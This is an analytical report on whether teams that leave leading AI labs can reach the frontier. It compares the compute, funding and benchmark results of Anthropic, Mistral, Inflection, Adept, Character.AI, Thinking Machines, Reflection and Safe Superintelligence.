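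Amazon followed in September 2023 with up to $4 billion and access to Trainium, its own AI chip. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* explained that training state-of-the-art models takes extensive resources, including compute. Amazon invested another $4 billion in 2024 and became Anthropic's main training partner.

The later agreements are so large that the companies describe them in gigawatts of electrical power. For comparison, all the data centres OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

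- In October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) agreed to provide up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.
- On 6 April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for capacity from 2027 onwards, which The Next Web (2026) put at about 3.5 gigawatts.
- Later in April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business for up to 5 gigawatts. It was already using over a million Trainium2 chips.
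- Between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion.

Getting this much capacity took engineering skill as well as money. Anthropic wrote software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and told investors that this took years of significant investment. The software lets it use several suppliers when chips are scarce. Engineers who left Anthropic would know how to build such software but would have to write it again.

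For most of this period, investors paid for the chips. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 amount, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw and Dina (2026) cites in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the earlier revenue figures from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the 2023 compute figure from Josh You's article.

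| Period | Compute | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $41 million | $10.60 |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $386 million | about $6.30 |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.55 |

A departing team that wanted to repeat this would need backers willing to spend several times the team's revenue on compute for years. But Anthropic used far less than it raised. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion beyond what customers paid.

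### From the first Claude to the top of the rankings

Guo and colleagues date the first closed tests of Claude to April 2022. Anthropic released the model in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

Independent rankings soon placed Anthropic's models near the top. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard set up by academic researchers, people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. In May 2023 Claude was second, behind GPT-4 and well ahead of Google's PaLM 2. In late March 2024 Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by a very narrow margin and took first place. The team reached second place about two years and five months after the December 2020 announcement, and first place after about three years and three months. Voters partly reward a pleasant style, so a top ranking doesn't prove that a model was the most capable at everything.

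Guo and colleagues report that Anthropic grew from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, up to November 2024. The people who had left OpenAI were therefore a small minority of its staff around the time it first reached the top.

Anthropic has not led continuously since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored a little below OpenAI's o1 on Anthropic's own index, although the full version of o1 had come out the previous December. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

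### Skill or chips

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best example for the view that Anthropic beat larger rivals through skill. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced. At the 2026 prices used above, $20 million to $50 million buys about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On Anthropic's index, the model scored above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Even if the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is ten times too high, OpenAI used at least twenty times as much compute on it as Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

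Yet the training run was only a small part of the model's development cost. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute in 2024, the year before the model's release, and the run cost one or two percent of that. The few tens of millions of dollars may not cover all of the training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably shares a pretrained model with its two predecessors, since all three have the same pretraining loss, and Anthropic did not say whether the figure included the cost of pretraining.

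Daniela Amodei made the general case for efficiency in January 2026. According to CNBC reporting cited in Chang and Hsiao's *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race*, she accepted that models still improve with compute but denied that this was the only way to succeed. Anthropic prioritized better algorithms and high-quality data, and she warned that buying too much compute early could leave a company with fixed costs it cannot sustain. In April OpenAI was telling investors that its compute was its advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). About a week later Anthropic signed its $100 billion agreement with Amazon. By October Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

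The dates also fit the view that the team reached the frontier only after it obtained frontier-scale compute. Claude 3 Opus took first place a year after the agreement with Google and six months after the one with Amazon. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, well above a tenth.

A strong Claude model built before Anthropic got chips from its cloud partners would be the best evidence of the team's skill, and the first Claude comes close. Closed tests of it began before either cloud agreement, and the released model beat Google's even though Google had far more chips. But Anthropic had raised $704 million by the end of April 2022, enough to rent a great deal of compute without a partner. Anthropic has not published the training compute of the early Claude models, and without that figure we can't tell how efficient the team was.

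Chips alone were not enough to match Anthropic. Like Meta, xAI was behind Anthropic in 2026, although Epoch AI estimates that it had more than half as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's advantage in methods. Based on the prospectus figure, Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was 46% of OpenAI's. By the lag formulas, a company with that budget and equally good methods would be three to five months behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o1 two months after o1's release, which is consistent with that lag and no advantage in methods. By November 2026 the two companies were level, although Anthropic had spent about $19 billion on compute in nine months and OpenAI had planned to spend $50 billion over the year. If OpenAI kept to its plan, Anthropic was getting perhaps twice as much from each dollar it spent on compute.

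Even twofold may overstate the gap, because OpenAI uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers. It spent about $8 billion, half of its compute budget, on research in 2025. If Anthropic split its compute spending that year roughly as Downing reports for early 2026, about $5 billion went to research, and OpenAI spent only 1.6 times as much on research compute.

Anthropic's access to chips depended on its team's skill. Investors put $124 million into a company without a product because of what its founders had done at OpenAI, and Amazon first invested after Anthropic had shown that it could build Claude. In an open market, a good enough team can use its reputation to get compute within a few months, which is how Anthropic narrowed a tenfold gap. It has since kept up with, and at times overtaken, a rival with about twice its compute, but it has never had to do so against one with ten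 times as much, as a team shut out of the chip market would.

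## Mistral, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: independence below the frontier, or absorption

Between 2021 and 2023, people from Google, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI founded four companies besides Anthropic to train their own large models. Each raised more than $100 million within about a year and a half. Only Mistral still competes as an independent developer, and its best model is far behind the leading ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the heads of the other three in 2024.

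| | Founders' earlier work | Money raised | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama at Meta, Chinchilla at DeepMind | about €5.8 billion, plus an $830 million loan | 4,000 for its latest model, 13,800 more financed in 2026 | Independent |
| Inflection | Co-founding DeepMind; AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess | $1.5 billion | 22,000 H100s planned | Leaders and most staff to Microsoft, March 2024 |
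| Adept | The Transformer; large models at OpenAI and Google | $415 million | Rented from Oracle, number unpublished | Leaders and much of the team to Amazon, June 2024 |
| Character.AI | The Transformer; Google's LaMDA chatbot | $193 million | Rented from Google, number unpublished | Founders to Google, August 2024 |

### Mistral's small models

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Two months later, with no product, they raised €105 million. They knew a great deal about getting the most from limited compute. Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla study, and Lample and Lacroix had helped build the first Llama models.

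Chinchilla's rule for dividing training compute between model size and data is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Llama's developers deliberately used far more. Their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training compute, but a smaller one takes much less compute to run. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute.

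Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The company said the work had taken three months, including the time to hire a team and rebuild its training software and data processing from scratch. In Mistral's tests, the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was almost twice its size, on every benchmark. Mistral has not published how much text it used. If it used 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, the training run took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost around $200,000 at the 2026 prices used earlier. With four times as much text, it would cost less than a million dollars.

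At that price, a team can test its ideas on a model the same size as the one it plans to release, so it doesn't have to guess from small trials how a scale-dependent method will behave in a run a thousand times larger. If the first attempt goes badly, the team can pay for another. This helps explain why the comparison of 809 models found that know-how matters most in smaller models. Mistral also had little competition. The leading American labs were focused on large closed models, so its main rival in small open models was Meta, which Lample and Lacroix had just left.

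Mistral 7B is weaker evidence of better methods than it seems, because the company may have trained it on much more text than Meta used. If so, the gain came partly from extra compute.

In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters. For each token, a small routing network picks two of eight expert blocks in every layer, so only about 13 billion parameters are active at a time. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, with less than a fifth of the computation per token of Llama 2 70B. This was an impressive result for a company eight months old, but GPT-3.5 had come out a year earlier, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4. On MMLU, an older and easier version of the MMLU-Pro test, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Mixtral scored 70.6%.

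### The cost of going larger

Mistral's founders told their first investors, in a memo that the news site Sifted published in June 2023, that they would need to raise another €200 million to train models that would exceed GPT-4. By the end of that year they had raised €385 million in new funding.

In February 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large, which scored 81.2% on MMLU. The company called it the second-best model available to anyone through an API (an interface for other companies' software), after GPT-4. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Mensch told the *Wall Street Journal* that Mistral Large had cost less than €20 million to train and that he wanted Mistral to be the most capital-efficient AI company in the world. Mistral's know-how probably helped a good deal, because the company got most of the way to GPT-4's performance for about a fifth of what Altman said GPT-4 cost.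 But Mistral also benefited from starting after OpenAI had shown what was possible, and from improvements in chips in the meantime.

The company then raised €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025, the latter in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a further €3 billion in 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and described the round as the largest any European technology company had completed. Part of the money is for training compute, but at the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the whole €3 billion would last about a month.

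Mistral has also begun buying its own chips. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors for a data centre near Paris. If each has the computing power of about two and a half H100s, the purchase is equivalent to some 35,000 H100s. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 34 times as large.

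A much bigger expansion depends on customers. In *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that ASML, the consultancy Capgemini and three other large companies and institutions had bought multi-year shares in future data centres. A gigawatt is about half the capacity OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. But the buyers are paying for computing power for their own use, so Mistral's researchers would get only what is left.

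Mistral has survived as an independent company partly because it sells models that a bank or a ministry can run on its own machines, beyond the reach of an American supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company pitched its latest release to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Such customers may accept a weaker model. Adept and Inflection had no comparable group of buyers.

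### Large 4 and its distance from the leaders

Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights at the end of the month. It is again a mixture of experts, with about a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in roughly two months. Maier (2026) puts the number of chips at 3,800 in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

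These figures allow a rough estimate of training compute. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At a quarter of that peak, 4,000 of them perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in sixty days. Efficient use of lower-precision arithmetic could double or triple this. The run therefore used roughly between an eighth and two-fifths of the 10^26 FLOP that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under. Mistral is much closer to Anthropic in the compute of a single run than in the size of its chip fleet. Its disadvantage is larger in other uses of chips, especially experiments and reinforcement learning.

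Mistral's best model, Large 4, scores 26 on the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 39 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The strongest models with downloadable weights in late October were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both at 32. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, scored 36 when the index's new version launched (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

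In early October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) gave the preview 38 points. Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests with harder ones later that month, so the fall from 38 to 26 doesn't mean that Large 4 got worse. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after the preview, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%.

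Large 4 is weakest in science. Raschka (2026) breaks its score into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Weighted the same way, the science results that Artificial Analysis published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come to about 67. In the two science tests, models carry out research workflows and solve research-level physics problems, abilities that people who want to limit frontier AI tend to care about.

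Mistral's own results are more favourable. It describes the released version as the best open-weight model for coding, and reports that in blind comparisons human graders preferred the model's code to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 56% of the time and to Claude Opus 5.5's 22% of the time. Mistral also claims a narrow lead on FrontierCode 2.0, where the test's makers scored its model at 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. But Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with its own software and got 28% for a version of the DeepSeek model, so a lead of 0.4 points is weak evidence that Mistral's model is better.

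Mistral says Lample's science team has grown from three people to about 300. A shortage of researchers with frontier experience is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap, though Mistral may well have fewer of the very best. Lample expects Large 4 to improve as it finishes reinforcement learning and Mistral adds training capacity.

### Inflection had a large cluster

If a shortage of chips keeps departing teams from the frontier, a team with plenty of chips should reach it and stay there. Inflection is a useful test because for a while it had about as much money as Anthropic and expected to have one of the largest AI clusters in the world.

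Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a leading DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They built Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, bringing its total to about $1.5 billion. Anthropic had announced almost as much funding by then. Inflection said it would build a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave.

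The team was also good at training models. Inflection-2, announced in November 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s, and the company reported that it beat Google's PaLM 2 on most benchmarks with similar compute. Inflection-2.5, released on 7 March 2024, averaged more than 94% of GPT-4's performance on the company's own tests, with 40% of the training compute. By then GPT-4 was nearly a year old, and Claude 3 Opus had come out three days earlier.

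Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft with most of their roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its name and turned to building custom AI for businesses.

So the simplest version of the compute argument is wrong. A cluster of 22,000 H100s running at a quarter of peak throughput could repeat a 10^25 FLOP training run in three weeks. Inflection has not said how much of its cluster was running by March 2024, but it had already trained a model close to GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the planned chips.

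Suleyman said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2023 that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within eighteen months. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model with 100 times its compute would need 2 × 10^27. Training it on Inflection's whole cluster would have taken more than eleven years at a quarter of the cluster's peak performance, and nearly four years at three quarters.

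Rivals were also buying faster. In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, sixteen times as many as Inflection planned. At $2 an hour each, 22,000 H100s rent for about $385 million a year, which Inflection could afford for a few years. Ten times as many would have cost $3.9 billion a year, more than twice what it had ever raised. Staying at the frontier requires a supply of compute that grows every year, which one large purchase doesn't provide.

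Sean White, who took over as Inflection's chief executive, later told TechCrunch that the company had stopped trying to compete on next-generation models. But in March 2024, Inflection had presented the change mainly as a move towards business customers.

The comparison with Anthropic suggests that skill and strategy also mattered. In mid-2023 Anthropic had very little revenue, but it had a highly ranked model and was selling it to businesses. Amazon and other investors then gave the next, larger sum to Anthropic, which had the better model and the clearer way to sell it.

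Suleyman's later record at Microsoft doesn't settle how good the team was. His group's first large model, MAI-1-preview, appeared in August 2025 and entered the leaderboard in thirteenth place. The group trained it on about 15,000 H100s, fewer than Inflection had planned to use. Until October 2025, an agreement with OpenAI also restricted how far Microsoft could go in building its own frontier models.

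### Adept and Character.AI

Adept's founders included David Luan, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar. Luan had been vice president of engineering at OpenAI and then led work on large models at Google. Vaswani and Parmar, two of the inventors of the Transformer, left Adept within a year to start another company. Adept wanted to build an agent that could use office software on a worker's behalf. By March 2023 it had raised $415 million. In January 2024 it released Fuyu-Heavy, a model that handles images and text. Adept described it as the third most capable model of that type, behind GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra, which it said were 10 to 20 times bigger. As with Mistral, a skilled team had got good results from a fairly small model.

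In June 2024 Luan, his remaining co-founders and much of the team moved to Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Adept gave the cost of training as a reason. It said that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for its models, and that it would now concentrate on the product.

Character.AI had an even stronger technical founder. Noam Shazeer was another inventor of the Transformer and had done pioneering work on mixtures of experts. He and Daniel De Freitas had built conversational models at Google, but the company was reluctant to release them, and the two left in 2021. Character.AI let people chat with invented characters. It raised $193 million, rented chips from Google's cloud business and trained its own models. It published too few benchmark results to judge how far those models were from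 the frontier.

Serving users took up much of Character.AI's compute. In June 2024 it was handling more than 20,000 requests a second, by its own estimate about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Its engineers had cut the cost of serving each request to less than a thirtieth of the late 2022 level, partly with a method that Shazeer had invented at Google. This is a good example of know-how replacing chips, but the savings came from running an existing model more cheaply rather than training a new one.

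In August 2024 Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees joined Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the start-up's technology. Character.AI said in its announcement that many more pretrained models had become available since it began, so it would rely more on models built by others. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that October that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and was extremely difficult to finance even on a very large start-up's budget.

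At Google, Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and in March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Google had thousands of other researchers, so he deserves only part of the credit. But his case shows that a founder who had stopped competing at the frontier with a start-up's chips could help lead the development of a frontier model once he had Google's chips.

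### Did they leave for the money?

The founders may have had commercial reasons that had little to do with compute. Pi was free and brought in hardly any revenue. Character.AI had millions of users, but most of them paid nothing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offered large sums, up to $2.7 billion, which were a good reason to sell even for a company with enough chips. A lack of compute is also a more flattering explanation than a product that didn't make money, so the companies' own statements deserve some suspicion.

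This objection is partly right. Inflection could have trained more models of the same size, and Adept and Character.AI could have continued for a time with smaller ones. None of them had run out of chips. The timing does little to settle the question either, because each company stopped competing at the frontier just as it lost the people who knew how.

The founders' next moves are more telling. Shazeer went back to building frontier models, and Luan set up an Amazon laboratory for research on agents. Both chose to continue similar work at companies with far more compute, though they could have done something else if they had lost interest in training large models or only wanted to be rich. Suleyman's move fits a commercial explanation better, because taking charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products gave him the customers that Pi lacked.

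The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a start-up pays for compute with revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue later. If frontier training had stayed as cheap as it was in 2021, Adept could have spent years looking for a business model on the $415 million it raised. By 2024, that sum covered only a few large runs and the experiments behind them, so a start-up with a weak business failed much sooner.

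In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* made a similar argument about newer start-ups, suggesting that the technology giants might buy promising companies that lacked resources and so bring their former employees' ideas back in-house. By then, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each hired a start-up's leaders. Epoch AI also doubts that movement between companies favours the followers much, because while some researchers go from OpenAI to Mistral, for example, others go the other way. A consolidated entity could also buy start-ups or hire their leaders, offering researchers who had left a salary and renewed access to its chips.

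### Counting the companies that fell short

Anthropic is the first example most people think of when they ask whether a departing team can reach the frontier, because it succeeded and became famous. Few people remember Adept. Judging the chances from Anthropic alone overstates them, just as looking only at restaurants that have been open for twenty years would overstate a new restaurant's chances.

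Including the four companies in this section, one of five reached the frontier. Five cases are too few to give a precise rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, one success in five would leave a 90% range of about 6% to 58%. Adept and Character.AI were aiming more at particular products than at the best general model, and without them the count is one in three.

The list is biased towards success because all five companies attracted large investments early on. It leaves out teams that couldn't raise money or never tried to. Counting everyone who left a leading lab hoping to compete with it would give a lower success rate.

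Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and its Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025. By then Musk had bought more than 100,000 chips for a single data centre in Memphis. Anthropic and xAI were the only two of these companies to reach the top, and the only two to obtain compute on roughly the leaders' scale. Mistral, Inflection and Adept all had excellent researchers and built models that were unusually good for their size or cost, but none of them led the frontier with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

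## Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection: the start-ups of 2024 to 2026

Between early 2024 and early 2025, former senior staff of OpenAI and DeepMind founded Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab. Investors have since put more than $14 billion into the three companies, so they started out much richer than Anthropic or Mistral did. They still have far less compute than the leaders, which makes them the closest recent parallel to a departing team. By early December 2026 Thinking Machines and Reflection had released models well behind the frontier, and SSI had released none.

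| | Thinking Machines | Reflection | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2025 | Early 2024 | June 2024 |
| Best-known founders | Mira Murati (OpenAI) | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (DeepMind) | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) |
| Staff | About 100 in early 2026 | About 230 | About 50 |
| Money raised | More than $2 billion | About $4.6 billion | About $8 billion |
| Main compute contract | At least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, from early 2027 | SpaceX chips for $150 million a month | Nvidia systems that raise its compute about tenfold |
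| Models released | Inkling, Inkling Small, Inkling 2 Small | Beam 1.0 | None |

The funding totals, and the staff numbers for Reflection and SSI, come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six new labs by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The staff number for Thinking Machines comes from an encyclopedia article, *Thinking Machines Lab*.

### Thinking Machines

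Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. She founded Thinking Machines with several former colleagues, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and in 2025 raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls this a record for a seed round, the first money a start-up raises. The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers train open-weight models further.

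Some of the founders soon left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, seventeen months after its founding. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion active for each token. The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The earlier formula for training compute, applied to the active parameters alone, gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about a ninth of the 10^26 FLOP that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under, and close to the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. Reinforcement learning took additional compute, but the company has not said how much.

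The team drew on other companies' work as well as what its members remembered from OpenAI. Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The company started post-training with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, then moved on to its own reinforcement learning.

Inkling was roughly ten or eleven months behind the frontier on two benchmarks. It scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, about the same as the 77.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA science questions, it scored 87.2%, slightly above the 85.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. The lag formulas give nine to fifteen months for a team with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good methods.

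That agreement is encouraging for a departing team, but two tests are weak evidence, and scores on both are approaching the maximum. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the bug-fixing test, Inkling scored 54.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80%.

Inkling matched the leaders in a few narrow areas. Thinking Machines trained the model to give accurate probabilities, using reinforcement learning on a large set of real-world questions with known outcomes. On ForecastBench, a test of predicting events, a version of Inkling without web search scored 61.1, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 59.1. Inkling also scored 79.8% on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, compared with 63.5% for Claude Fable 5. A small team can evidently reach the frontier in an area it trains for directly.

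Thinking Machines has a much larger supply of chips on order. In March 2026 Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in the company, and the two agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, starting in early 2027. Judging by OpenAI's bill for 2025, using a gigawatt probably costs more than $8 billion a year, four times what Thinking Machines raised in its seed round. The company will need a lot more money to carry out the agreement, which is partly why FutureSearch expects it to have about 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, with a range from 0.15 to 1.8.

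### Reflection

Laskin and Antonoglou left DeepMind, where Antonoglou had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and spent Reflection's first year building agents that write software. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion and decided to build open-weight models instead, aiming to make Reflection an American alternative to DeepSeek. According to FutureSearch, the company raised about $2.5 billion more in March 2026 and grew from roughly 60 people to 230 in less than a year.

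Since June 2026, Reflection has rented chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for about $150 million a month. At $2 an hour for an H100, this would pay for roughly 100,000 of them. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take that many H100s about six weeks, so Reflection can afford one, but it can't afford nearly as many experiments as the leaders. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was about 22 times as large.

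Reflection's supply of compute is also insecure. Either side can end the SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX owns xAI, so Reflection rents from a competitor. In July, Reflection signed a second contract, worth $1 billion, with Nebius, a company that rents out AI computers. Nebius also has a five-year deal with Meta worth up to $27 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model trained to finish tasks in fewer tokens, which makes each task cheaper. By Reflection's own figures, Beam trailed the best Chinese models on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1.

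FutureSearch reports that Reflection's Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release, when fifth place was 54. Reflection presented the model as a quick preview and trained it in under four weeks on fairly modest compute, according to FutureSearch. A larger model is due in early 2027. Beam is therefore a poor measure of the best model Reflection could build with its team and chips.

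Reflection AI may not stay independent for long. Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia was in early talks that October to buy the company or invest more in it (*Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it*, 2026). Nvidia already had an $800 million stake, and Constantin explains that it could hire Reflection's staff and take over its technology without a lengthy review by regulators (*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google had used similar deals to absorb Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

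### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). They aimed to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without selling other products in the meantime. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

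In July 2026, Nvidia invested in SSI and promised it access to Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude (Nvidia, 2026). eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion. Together with about $3 billion from earlier rounds, this comes to about $160 million per employee. SSI has not published how much compute it had before, so outsiders can't calculate how many chips the increase represents.

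Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI's compute disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because the big labs use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, while SSI only does research. Customers do take a large share, but OpenAI still spent about $8 billion on research compute alone in 2025, more than twice what SSI had raised in total.

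SSI has published no model, paper or product, so outsiders can't tell whether it has a model close to the frontier. It therefore isn't yet evidence for or against the idea that a small team can catch up.

### Why the released models trail

Because of the changes to the Artificial Analysis index, the scores below are comparable only within a column.

| | July 2026 | Early to mid-October | Version 5, from late October |
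|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 | 25 | |
| Inkling Small | 40 | 26 | |
| Beam 1.0 | | 30 | 17.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | | | 31 |
| Best open-weight model | | 46 | 46.5 |
| Best model overall | | 58 | 65 |

Compute is the obvious explanation for the gap with the top models, and Inkling's training provides some direct evidence for it. Thinking Machines had the model make more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Its reasoning scores rose by about the same amount each time the amount of training doubled. This trend had not levelled off when training stopped, so more chips would have made Inkling better.

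Thinking Machines could still have paid for a much larger final run than Inkling's, but only by doing far fewer experiments relative to the size of the run. At the prices used earlier, Inkling's 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $25 million, roughly 1% of what the company had raised. If the final run took the 9.6% of research compute assumed earlier, the whole programme cost about $260 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP and the research behind it would cost $2.3 billion, more than the entire seed round.

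The size of the run also doesn't explain why Inkling trailed other open-weight models. Figures in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the small American AI company Magic, imply that pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than Inkling's pretraining took, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher on most of the reasoning and coding tests in Thinking Machines' own comparison. Some of Inkling's compute went into images, audio and video, which those tests don't cover, but a less efficient training recipe probably accounts for part of the difference.

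The company's later models support this explanation. Two weeks after Inkling, it released Inkling Small, which has less than a third as many active parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) scored it at 40, against 41 for Inkling. Thinking Machines credits better pretraining data and an improved recipe. The team had learned enough from its first big run to nearly match the result with a much smaller model.

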